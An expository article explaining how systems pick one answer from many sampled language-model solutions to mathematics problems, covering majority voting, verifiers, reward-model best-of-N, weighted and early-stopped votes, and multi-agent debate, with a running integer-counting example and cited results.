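# How systems choose among sampled solutions to mathematics problems: voting, agent consensus, reward models, code execution and Lean proof checking

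## Choosing one answer from many sampled solutions

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it means the same model can write two solutions to the same mathematics problem that reach different answers. On a hard problem, developers draw many solutions in the hope that at least one is right. Each sampled solution, with its reasoning and final answer, is called a candidate. Because the user wants one answer, the system needs a selector, which is any rule that picks one candidate or one answer without knowing the correct answer.

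The running example is to count the ordered pairs of integers that satisfy x² + y² = 25. The correct answer is 12. Eight pairs use 3 and 4, in either order and with either sign on each number, and four contain a zero, namely (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 5) and (0, −5). Suppose a model samples eight solutions. Four omit the pairs containing a zero and get 8, three get 12, and one gets 16 because it counts each pair containing a zero twice, as if 0 and −0 were different numbers.

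Selectors differ mainly in what information they use. Majority vote uses only the final answers and returns the most common one, which here is 8, so it fails. Agent consensus also ends in a comparison of answers, but the agents (several models, or several copies of one) can first exchange arguments and revise. An outcome reward model is trained to give a whole solution one score for the likely correctness of its final answer. A process reward model scores each step, so it could give a low score to the exact line in four of the candidates that states the list of pairs is complete. A generative verifier is a language model that writes an analysis before its verdict, so it could name the missing pairs.

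Two more families of methods use code execution or formal proof checking instead of a model's reading of the solution. A short program can try every pair with x and y between −5 and 5 and print 12, and a selector can compare that output with the candidates' answers. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, can check a formal proof that the count is 12, provided someone has first stated the problem correctly in Lean's notation.

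### Coverage and the selection gap

No selector can pick a correct candidate from a pool that has none. Coverage, often written as pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. Only the final answer has to be correct, so a candidate that reached 12 through two errors that cancel would count. The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the returned answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity the generation-verification gap. With the eight candidates above, coverage on the counting problem is 1 and the accuracy of the majority vote is 0, so the selection gap is 1, the maximum.

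To measure coverage at k candidates, researchers rarely draw just k, since the result would depend too much on luck. They draw a larger number N, count the C correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of size k contains at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k from the N − C wrong candidates) / (number of ways to choose k from all N)

For the counting problem at k = 2, 10 of the 28 possible pairs contain only wrong candidates, so the estimate is 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64.

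*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made the selection gap famous. The team drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two of Meta's open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The mathematics problems were 128 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), 128 from MATH (harder, competition-style problems) and 130 that other researchers had already written in formal notation for Lean to check. For GSM8K and MATH, which had no automatic checker, the team tried choosing an answer by majority vote, by highest reward-model score, and by a vote weighted by those scores.

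On MATH, the smaller model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement by any of the three selectors was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyzed the samples Brown and colleagues released and reports majority voting near 43% and coverage of 98%. The two accounts of voting differ by a point or two, which is small compared with the gap of about 55 points between voting and coverage. On the easier GSM8K, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, find that the same model reaches 100% coverage but voting levels off at 87%, because voting picks the model's most frequent answer whether or not it is right.

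Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had ended in the correct GSM8K answer and judged 96 of them sound. Even on problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 were sound, and three of the other four belonged to a problem whose official answer was wrong. This is some reassurance that coverage isn't greatly inflated by lucky answers among ten thousand attempts, which a selector couldn't be blamed for missing. But the check concerns grade-school problems, and on MATH the last few percentage points of coverage come from much rarer successes.

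Today's models leave a narrower gap, at least at modest sample sizes. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models (models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer) on 150 competition problems, some from 2026 contests, and sampled 16 responses to each problem from each model. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 responses had the correct answer in 87.7%, a gap of about nine points. The two gaps don't measure a trend because the problems are different and the samples far fewer than in 2024.

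When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the sampled solutions only 43% of the time (95% interval 32% to 56%). For these models and problems, a perfect selector would therefore correct somewhat less than half of the vote's errors. Correcting the rest would require new candidates.

### Checkers that accept or reject

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own, from ranking, which picks the best candidate. The two are often called by the same name, but they have different limits as the number of candidates grows. Iyengar derives an exact formula for each.

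Take verification first, on a single problem. A candidate is correct with probability p. The checker accepts a correct candidate with probability t, its true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false acceptance rate. The probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted is

a = tp

and the probability that the checker accepts it at all, rightly or wrongly, is

s = a + f(1 − p).

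The system draws N candidates and returns one at random from those the checker accepts. If the checker accepts none, the system returns nothing, which the formula counts as a failure.

Two things have to go right. The checker must accept at least one candidate, and since it rejects each with probability 1 − s, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. The candidate returned must also be correct. Among accepted candidates a share a/s is correct, and for independent candidates this share is the same however many others got through. So

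probability of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the first stays constant, so their product approaches a/s. This limit is the precision ceiling, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and more sampling cannot raise it.

Let p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Then a = 0.27, s = 0.34 and the ceiling is 0.794. Eight candidates give 0.766, while coverage at eight is 0.942 and still rising. If the checker's false acceptance rate falls to 0.01, the ceiling rises to 0.975. Raising the true acceptance rate from 0.9 to 1, with f left at 0.1, lifts the ceiling only to 0.811. False acceptances do more harm here because the checker can't distinguish them from correct acceptances, and further sampling produces more of both. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a wrongly rejected candidate can be made up for with some more sampling.

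With a single candidate, the formula gives 0.27, less than the 0.3 the model would score without a checker, because the checker rejects some correct solutions and there is no second attempt. Iyengar finds the same effect in real data on software repairs, where filtering a single attempt through a language-model checker lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The formula assumes that, for a given problem, each candidate and the checker's verdict on it are independent of the other candidates and their verdicts. Ordinary repeated sampling comes close to this, at least for correctness. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of 256 samples per problem on 500 MATH problems, and found that a problem's success rate varied barely more between sessions than chance would produce. The assumption fails if later attempts can build on earlier ones, or if a system branches several candidates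 from a shared opening. Iyengar also warns that the formula's predictions may be biased, especially at large N, because it does not model dependence such as duplicate or near-duplicate candidates.

Independence does not require the errors to be varied. A checker for the counting problem might accept all three correct candidates and every candidate ending in 8 or 12, but reject the 16. It would then accept four of the five wrong candidates, so t = 1 and f = 0.8 on this problem. With p = 3/8, the ceiling is 3/7, or 0.43, because three of the seven accepted candidates are correct. The formula still holds, even though the checker is very bad at this problem. Real checkers have such blind spots too. When Iyengar examined eight language models serving as judges of MATH-500 solutions, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers.

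For this reason, one has to apply the formula to each problem separately and then average the results. Using the average solve rate instead can give a badly wrong estimate. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, and if every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Applying the formula to each problem's own solve rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

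The precision ceiling also falls when p varies between problems. Suppose t and f are still 0.9 and 0.1, but half the problems have p = 0.55 and half have p = 0.05, so the average is still 0.3. The ceiling is then 0.917 on the first half and 0.321 on the second, which limits overall accuracy to 0.619, compared with 0.794 if every problem had p = 0.3. A checker with the same error rates on every problem is least useful on the hard ones, because wrong candidates so outnumber correct ones there that even if it accepts only a small share of them, most accepted candidates are wrong.

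The phrase "false positive rate" can also mislead, because it can mean either the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, which is one minus the precision ceiling, or the share of wrong candidates that are accepted, which is f. Stroebl and colleagues studied the first on short programming tasks, with a small set of tests as the checker and a larger set as the truth, and found that accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar studied the second on the same kind of data and found that the tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when a stronger model wrote them. They accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and 31% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. These findings are compatible. Suppose, with t = 1, that a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 and a strong one has p = 0.9 and f = 0.31. The strong model's wrong programs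 pass about twenty times as often, but its precision ceiling is 0.97 against the weak model's 0.88, because far fewer of its programs are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues conclude from this that if a strong model's accuracy on one attempt exceeds a weak model's precision ceiling, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling against that checker, no matter how many samples it draws.

The formula also treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, although they often aren't. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct answer a value of 1, no answer a value of 0, and a wrong answer a penalty that they varied from 0 to 8. In the running example, with a = 0.27 and a wrong-and-accepted probability of 0.07, returning an accepted candidate has a higher expected value than not answering only if the penalty is below 0.27/0.07, or about 3.9. On their programming tasks, the best number of attempts was often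 below ten even with no penalty for computation, because the problems that still lack an accepted candidate after several tries tend to be the hard ones.

### Selectors that take the highest score

Many selectors give each candidate a score instead of a verdict, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, has a different limit because drawing more candidates pushes the winning score up. When N is large enough, the winner nearly always comes from the very top of the score range, so accuracy depends on what fraction of the candidates there are correct, rather than on the average precision of all candidates above some threshold.

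Two invented scorers illustrate the difference. Both use three score levels, and 300 of every 1,000 candidates are correct. Each scorer gives the low score to 660 candidates, of which 30 are correct, and a middle or top score to the other 340, of which 270 are correct. A checker that accepted the middle and top levels would therefore have the rates used above, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Scorer A gives its top score to 105 candidates, of which 100 are correct. Scorer B gives its top score to 50, of which only 20 are correct. The other 30 might be polished solutions with a confidently stated error in the middle.

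Iyengar's formula for this case adds up over the score levels. The highest level that any of N candidates reaches is level b with probability R(b)^N − R(b − 1)^N, where R(b) is the share of candidates at level b or below and R is 0 beneath the lowest level. Multiplying that by the share of correct candidates at the level, and summing, gives the two right-hand columns:

| Candidates drawn (N) | Coverage | Random choice among accepted | Best-of-N, scorer A | Best-of-N, scorer B |
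|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.270 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.643 | 0.677 | 0.621 |
| 8 | 0.942 | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.677 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.793 | 0.913 | 0.602 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.952 | 0.417 |

Scorer A ends near 100/105, well above 0.794, the ceiling for random choice among accepted candidates. Scorer B improves up to about eight candidates, then declines toward 20/50. Random choice among accepted candidates never declines like this on a single problem.

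With four candidates, the two scorers are less than six points apart, and one could not predict from those early figures how far they will diverge. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, prove that accuracy at large budgets cannot, in general, be predicted from accuracy at small ones. They also compare best-of-N with rejection sampling, in which the system draws candidates until one clears a threshold. Rejection sampling is more accurate for the same computation, but the two methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited computation.

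Weaver, a method from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines the outputs of many reward models and language-model judges into one score. Iyengar tested it on MATH-500 by returning the highest-scoring candidate from pools of 4 to 64. Accuracy was between 86% and 93%, compared with about 81% when accept-or-reject judges made the selection. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure reached only about 43%, while a single call to one judge reached 46% to 49%.

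## Majority vote over final answers

To take a majority vote, a system samples N solutions to a problem, extracts the final answer from each, merges different ways of writing the same answer, and returns the answer with the most votes, even if that is not more than half. In the running example, the answer 8 wins with four of the eight votes, although all four solutions that reached it omit the same pairs.

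Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method under the name self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. For arithmetic problems, their extractor took the first number after the words "The answer is", a format the model had picked up from worked examples in its prompt. Harder problems can have fractions, roots or intervals as answers, and the result of the vote can then depend on which answers the system counts as equal. Suppose four of seven candidates reach one half, two writing 1/2 and two writing 0.5, while the other three reach 2. A system that compares the answers as text returns 2, but one that recognizes 1/2 and 0.5 as equal returns one half. Bay and Yearick used math-verify, a program that parses mathematical expressions and tests them for equality, to grade answers to MATH-500. On another set of MATH samples, their extractor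 could read only plain numbers, so they reported no voting accuracy for that set.

Some solutions contain no readable answer. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, dropped these before counting, and this helped some of the weaker models they tested. Ties also need a rule, and Aeeneh, Zlatanov and Yu (2023), in *New Bounds on the Accuracy of Majority Voting for Multi-Class Classification*, choose at random among the tied answers. Under that rule, voting needs at least three samples to help, because two samples either agree or the choice between them is random, which is exactly as accurate as using a single sample.

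Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because there are usually several valid ways to reach a problem's one correct answer, while mistaken solutions are less likely to agree with each other. They tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on GSM8K. A single solution, written by taking the most probable token at every step, was right 56.5% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a vote over 40 sampled solutions. Most of the gain in their experiments came from the first five or ten samples.

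They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the solution's text, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities. When they averaged the weights for each answer instead of adding them, accuracy fell to 22.1%. Averaging ignores how many solutions gave each answer, so an answer that appears once can beat one that appears thirty times.

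Voting still helps stronger models. Komiyama and colleagues drew five solutions per problem from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on the 30 problems of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Picking one of the five at random gave 76.3% accuracy, and voting raised it to 85.4%. A perfect selector would have reached 91.0%, so voting gained about nine of the fifteen points available.

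### The limit set by the modal answer

For a given problem, prompt and sampling setting, the model has a fixed probability of giving each answer. As the number of independent samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches that probability, so the majority vote converges to the answer the model gives most often. Accuracy on that problem therefore approaches 1 if this answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, even though coverage approaches 1 for any problem the model can sometimes solve.

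A correct answer can win with a small share of the samples. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over sixteen wrong answers, 5% each. After 100 samples, the correct answer has about 20 votes and each wrong answer has about five, and the vote is right roughly 99% of the time. Now suppose the model is right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with the remaining 15% scattered. The vote is right 40% of the time with one sample, about 43% with ten, 29% with 100 and 4% with 1,000. It improves slightly at first because the scattered answers soon stop winning, then gets worse because the most common wrong answer wins more often as samples are added.

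On yes-or-no questions errors can't scatter, so the correct answer needs more than half of the model's probability.

How quickly the vote settles depends on the two leading answers. If their probabilities are a and b, with a the larger, the probability that the second has at least as many votes as the first after N samples is at most

(1 − (√a − √b)²)^N.

The base of this power is 0.95 for 20% against 5%, and about 0.9985 for 45% against 40%. Aeeneh and colleagues prove more generally that when independent voters choose among many options, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of voters under certain conditions and grows otherwise.

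As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems whose modal answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling. It explains the 13-point gap between coverage and voting for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. They found a wider gap with the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 256 samples for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Coverage reached 88%, but voting had levelled off at about 45% by 64 samples. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems the model usually gets wrong. On those problems, its errors were split among different answers, and the correct answer was still the most common.

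Bay and Yearick suggest that the number of samples worth drawing for a vote is on the order of the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. This is too optimistic when two answers nearly tie. In the 45% against 40% example the effective number is below three, yet the vote needs about 1,800 samples before it returns the modal answer 99% of the time. (Since the modal answer there is wrong, nobody should want to pay for them.)

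The title *When More Sampling Hurts* describes individual problems better than benchmark averages. More samples help voting on problems where the model's most likely answer is correct and hurt it where that answer is wrong, but the gains can outweigh the losses in an average over many problems. Komiyama and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b's voting accuracy was higher with 100 samples than with 10 on all four test sets.

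Bay and Yearick also derive a limit on something else, the precision with which samples estimate a model's average accuracy on a benchmark. Repeated attempts at one problem reveal a lot about that problem but little about the others. If ρ is the correlation in correctness between two attempts at the same problem, measured across the whole benchmark, then n attempts per problem carry as much information about the average as

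n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. In the GSM8K and MATH samples that Brown and colleagues released, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so 10,000 attempts per problem were worth about two. An evaluator who wants a more precise average should add problems. This limit has no bearing on how many samples a vote needs, because ρ here comes almost entirely from differences in difficulty between problems, and a vote takes place within one problem.

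### Attempts to make the voters differ

When a model's samples often share the same wrong answer, mixing in samples from a different model might help. Suppose two models each give the correct answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, with a different wrong answer for each model. Voting over either model's samples alone fails. In an equal mixture, the correct answer still has 40%, while each of the two wrong answers drops to 22.5%, so the vote succeeds without the models exchanging arguments.

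Komiyama and colleagues found a small effect of this kind on AIME 2025. With unlimited samples, voting would reach 90.0% with gpt-oss-20b, 73.0% with a weaker model from Nvidia, and 93.3% with a mixture of the two. The mixture's gain over gpt-oss-20b amounts to one of the 30 problems. In a fairer test, they chose the mixing weights on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025. The mixture matched or beat its best single model in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

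Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried to obtain the same benefit from one model by varying its prompt on AIMO 3, the third progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad. Systems had five hours on one graphics processor to answer 50 olympiad-level problems. Every answer was an integer from 0 to 99,999, so matching answers were easy to group. The system ran gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model above, eight times per problem, with each attempt able to run Python code. It gave somewhat more weight to attempts in which the model's token probabilities showed less uncertainty.

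The standard prompt was an instruction for the model to explore, plan, solve and verify. Three alternative prompts were instructions to begin with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints on the answer, and to classify the problem and recall standard techniques. Nitarach later added a prompt with an instruction to write code first.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
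| Standard only, 21 runs | mean 39.3, range 34 to 42 |
| Five standard, one of each alternative | 40 |
| Three standard, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |
| Code first only, three runs | 41, 38, 34 |

The data are too thin to support Nitarach's reading that scores decline steadily with more diversity. Each mixture ran once, and the 21 identical baseline runs had a standard deviation of 1.7, so scores of 40, 40 and 38 are all compatible with no effect. A large benefit is still unlikely, and the code-first runs show that one lucky score of 41 could easily have been mistaken for a real improvement. Nitarach also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5, which makes the attempts more alike and should give varied prompts more room to help. At that temperature, the equal mixture scored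 36 and the standard prompt scored 38, again in single runs.

Nitarach gives two reasons for the failure. The alternative prompts were weaker, so replacing standard attempts with them lowered the attempts' average accuracy. Random sampling at the usual temperature had also already made the attempts' errors nearly independent, so varying the prompts could add little independence.

The evidence for near-independence is 19 estimates of the correlation between attempts, all of them negative. But the formula behind them gives a negative number whatever the votes are. With v correct votes out of N, it is

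[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)],

which simplifies to −1/(N − 1) whenever v is neither 0 nor N. Eight attempts always give −0.143, and three always give −0.5. These estimates say nothing about the model.

The conclusion is still plausible for other reasons. Samples from the same prompt are independent once the problem is fixed, and Bay and Yearick's results from repeated sessions with a different model are consistent with this. The samples share a wrong answer because it is the most common answer to that problem, and a new prompt helps only on problems where it makes the correct answer the most common one. Early results from Wang and colleagues suggested that prompts are a poor source of variety. On GSM8K, Google's LaMDA-137B solved 17.1% of problems with one solution, 19.2% with a vote over 40 orderings of the examples in the prompt, and 27.7% with a vote over 40 random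 samples.

Changing the model had a much larger effect in Nitarach's runs. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, with the same eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs. With 32 attempts, it scored 26 in a single run, because the attempts shared the same five hours and each had less time to finish.

Nitarach estimates that about six problems were lost to selection. The competition's organizers estimate that gpt-oss-120b's coverage with 20 samples is about 45.5 problems, with a 95% interval from 43 to 48. That is 6.2 above the baseline mean but only 3.5 above the best run, which is the comparison Nitarach names. Some of the difference comes from drawing 20 candidates instead of eight, so the loss to selection from the actual pools was probably smaller.

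### Weighting the votes

A weighted vote adds up weights instead of counting solutions. With many samples, it converges on the answer with the largest product of probability and average weight. In the 45% against 40% example, the correct answer wins if its solutions' average weight is more than 1.125 times that of the rival answer's solutions. In the running example, the three solutions ending in 12 need more than 4/3 the average weight of the four ending in 8 to win. A separately trained reward model can supply the weights, but other sources require fewer resources.

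Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, asked the model itself. After each solution they added a short request to rate it 0 or 1, and took the probability the model gave to the token 1 as its confidence c. The weight of solution i is

exp(cᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/T),

where the sum runs over all the solutions to the problem. A very large T makes the weights equal, which is a plain vote, and a T near zero leaves only the most confident solution. Across nine open models and four sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions, ten weighted solutions were as accurate on average as 18.6 unweighted ones. The request costs little, about 20 tokens to read and one to write. However, the researchers tuned T on a tenth of the questions, so the method needs some problems with known answers.

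They compared several ways of eliciting confidence, and the best-calibrated one helped the vote least. Confidence is well calibrated if, for instance, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. A model could be well calibrated by giving 0.95 to every solution of an easy problem and 0.05 to every solution of a hard one, but then all the votes on each problem would have equal weight. Confidence helps the vote only if it separates right from wrong solutions to the same problem. When one right and one wrong solution to a problem were compared, the method above gave the right one higher confidence 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This signal is weak, and it is useful mainly because it takes little extra computation.

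Length is another. Reasoning models' wrong solutions tend to be longer than their right ones, perhaps because a model that is stuck keeps repeating itself. Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, give each solution the weight

1 / (1 + exp(−w₁l − w₀)),

where l is its length in standard deviations above or below an average taken from the first question. They start with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1, so a solution one standard deviation shorter than average has a weight of 0.73 and one equally far above it has 0.27. Before each vote, the method adjusts w₀ and w₁ by treating the plain majority answer as correct, a shortcut that also lets some training methods do without an answer key.

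With four solutions per question, length-weighted voting averaged 73.7% accuracy across three reasoning models and four test sets, compared with 71.8% for plain voting. The results varied a good deal. On one half of AIME 2025, which is only 15 problems, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 79.4% with length weights and 93.3% without. Length weights could fail on the counting problem, because a solution that omits the pairs containing a zero has fewer cases to write out and may well be shorter than a correct one. The adjustment wouldn't help, since it would label the four solutions ending in 8 as correct.

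### Stopping early

Nearly all the computing time in voting goes to generating the solutions. Parascandolo and colleagues report that sampling four solutions to an AIME problem with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus took an hour on one graphics processor, and everything after that took 0.6 milliseconds. The outcome of many votes is clear long before the last sample, so a system can save the most time by stopping once the result is no longer in doubt.

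Komiyama and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. After each sample, they estimate the probability P that the current leader is the model's true modal answer, allowing for answers that haven't appeared yet. They then compute approximately

s × P / (1 − P),

where s is the number of different answers so far, and stop when the result passes a chosen threshold or the budget runs out. With their settings, three identical answers in a row give a value of about 90. The running example's tally of four, three and one gives at most about 5, so a system with a threshold of 10 would stop in the first case and continue in the second.

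With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, this rule needed an average of three samples to match voting with a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed 100. It saved proportionally fewer tokens, because it stops soonest on easy problems, whose solutions are short. The rule also tests only whether the leading answer is the model's most probable one. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 90% of the time, the system stops after a few samples and returns that answer. It can use the whole sampling budget when two answers are nearly tied.

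Nitarach's system used a simpler rule, canceling the remaining attempts once four of the eight gave the same answer. In a plain count, the other four could then at most tie. On the counting problem, this rule would stop sampling as soon as four attempts had produced the answer 8.

### Problems that ask for a proof

Wang and colleagues note that self-consistency applies only when the final answer comes from a fixed set, but they suggest it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two texts agree. Such a measure would be hard to define for proofs. Suppose the task is to prove that x² + y² = 25 has exactly 12 integer solutions. If the system compares whole proofs, no two are likely to match, so each gets one vote. If it compares only conclusions, every candidate ends with the statement in the question, so the vote is unanimous and a proof that omits a case counts as much as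 a complete one.

Even if the system could group proofs by method, the proofs in the largest group might all contain the same mistake. A milder form of this difficulty arises when the answer is a number but the user also wants to see the working. If 12 won the vote, three solutions would remain, and the vote count would not help the system pick the one with sound reasoning.

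## Agreement among several agents

When several agents settle on one answer, developers often call this a consensus. They use the word for three procedures. Copies of one model can solve the problem independently and vote, which is the majority vote described earlier. Different models can also solve it independently and vote. In the third procedure, which researchers call multi-agent debate, copies of one model or different models read one another's solutions and revise their own before a final vote.

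A vote among different models can avoid a wrong answer that one of them favors, as in the mixtures that Komiyama and colleagues tested, but it can also be less accurate than its best member. Suppose a strong model solves a given problem 80% of the time and two weaker ones each solve it 40% of the time, all independently, and no two wrong answers ever match. With one vote each and random tie-breaking, the panel is right about 67% of the time, compared with 80% for the strong model alone.

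### One round of debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced multiagent debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives the prompts for a version in which every agent reads every other agent's solution. In this version, each agent first solves the problem alone. The system then sends each agent a new prompt containing the other agents' solutions, its own solution, the question again, and an instruction to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice" in revising. All the agents answer at the same time, which completes one round. After the last round, the system takes a majority vote over the agents' latest answers.

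With N agents and T rounds, this takes N(T + 1) model calls. Five agents and two rounds take 15 calls, three times as many as a vote among the same five agents. The later calls also have longer prompts because each prompt contains N solutions, for a total of N² solutions per round.

Suppose the eight sampled solutions to the counting problem are the agents' first answers: four for 8, three for 12 and one for 16. One of the agents that reached 12 has written out the pair (0, 5). Any agent can check in one line that 0 + 25 = 25, and the four that answered 8 can see that their lists lack this pair. If they check, they will probably find the other three pairs with a zero and change to 12. The vote would then be at least seven to one for the correct answer.

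The same agents could instead defer to the most common answer. The agent with 16 and the three with 12 then switch to 8, and all eight agree. A plain vote would also have returned 8, but the debate has removed the three correct candidates from the pool, where a better selector might have found them. The unanimous result looks like strong evidence, but it consists of the original four votes and four copies. A system that uses debate should therefore keep the agents' first solutions.

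In *Hear Both Sides*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a case in which standard debate among three agents failed to overturn a wrong majority. Two agents answered 117 to an arithmetic problem, and the third gave the correct answer, 124.

Agents' stated confidence can have an effect similar to that of their numbers. In *CortexDebate*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) warn that overconfident agents can dominate a debate. They built a panel of five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and capped stated confidence at 0.8. Each agent read responses only from peers with above-average weights. A peer's weight rose with its size and training data, its past confidence, its participation in the debate, and how much its earlier text had differed from the reader's. They report gains of up to 10 percentage points on MATH over earlier methods, but their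 main test used only 100 problems per benchmark. Five rounds of debate would take 30 model calls, compared with five for a single vote from each model.

### Separating the vote from the discussion

Many early studies compared debate with a single agent, so a debate that ended in a vote could win because of the vote alone. Choi and colleagues therefore also took a vote over the agents' first answers, before any agent had read another's. They ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and, separately, five copies of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, small open models from Alibaba and Meta, for two, three and five rounds. The seven benchmarks included 100 arithmetic expressions and 300 GSM8K problems. The other five covered medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and judging which of two texts people preferred.

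These are the accuracies, in percent, when every agent read all the others for two rounds:

| Model and benchmark | One agent | Vote of five | Vote after debate | Gain from voting | Change from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 81.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 | +17.6 | −23.0 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 88.7 | +6.9 | −5.3 |
| Qwen, all seven | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | +4.9 | −3.1 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 73.2 | 89.0 | 82.0 | +15.8 | −7.0 |
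| Llama, GSM8K | 73.9 | 87.3 | 79.3 | +13.4 | −8.0 |
| Llama, all seven | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | +10.4 | −3.1 |

On mathematics, the whole gain came from voting, and debate reduced or erased it. After five rounds of debate, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 83.3%. On four of the five other benchmarks, Qwen scored one to three points higher with debate than with the vote. Giving the agents different roles did not prevent the drop on GSM8K. When the five Qwen agents were prompted to act as an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer, the vote scored 93.7%, and two rounds of debate reduced this to 80.3%.

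The harm from debate may be mostly limited to small models. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and debate scored 94.0%, so the extra calls that debate requires still did not improve accuracy.

The comparison also depends on how the software extracts answers. Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answers in a fixed format. When they used the answer extractor of Du and colleagues instead, the GSM8K result for Qwen reversed, and debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. The older extractor missed many correct answers, so some of the benefit of debate in earlier studies may have come from agents rewriting their answers in a form the software could read. Results also differ between papers that use the same model and benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues ran four copies of Llama3.1-8B on GSM8K and got 85.4% from both standard debate and voting.

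### Why the theories disagree

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. It gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's tally, and after each round it adds the answers it has just read, its own included. (The formal version adds a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which does not change these probabilities.) Let p be the agent's probability of giving the correct answer and S the sum of its tallies, so the correct answer's tally is pS. If the N agents it reads also have an average probability of p, they add Np correct answers in expectation, and the expected new probability is

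(pS + Np) / (S + N) = p.

In the running example, suppose eight identical agents each start with tallies of four for the answer 8, three for 12 and one for 16. Each gives 12 with probability 3/8. If five of them say 12, the probability rises to (3 + 5)/16, or 1/2, and if only one does, it falls to 1/4. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the new probability is still 3/8. This makes the probability a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

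The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition, but a panel of different agents might not.

The theorem is about the accuracy of individual agents, which can stay constant while the accuracy of their vote changes. Suppose five agents independently choose between two answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. Their majority vote is then right 68% of the time. If all five then copy one agent chosen at random, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 60%. If they all copy the majority instead, each agent's accuracy rises to 68% and the vote's accuracy doesn't change. An experimenter who measured only individual accuracy would count this last case as a success for debate.

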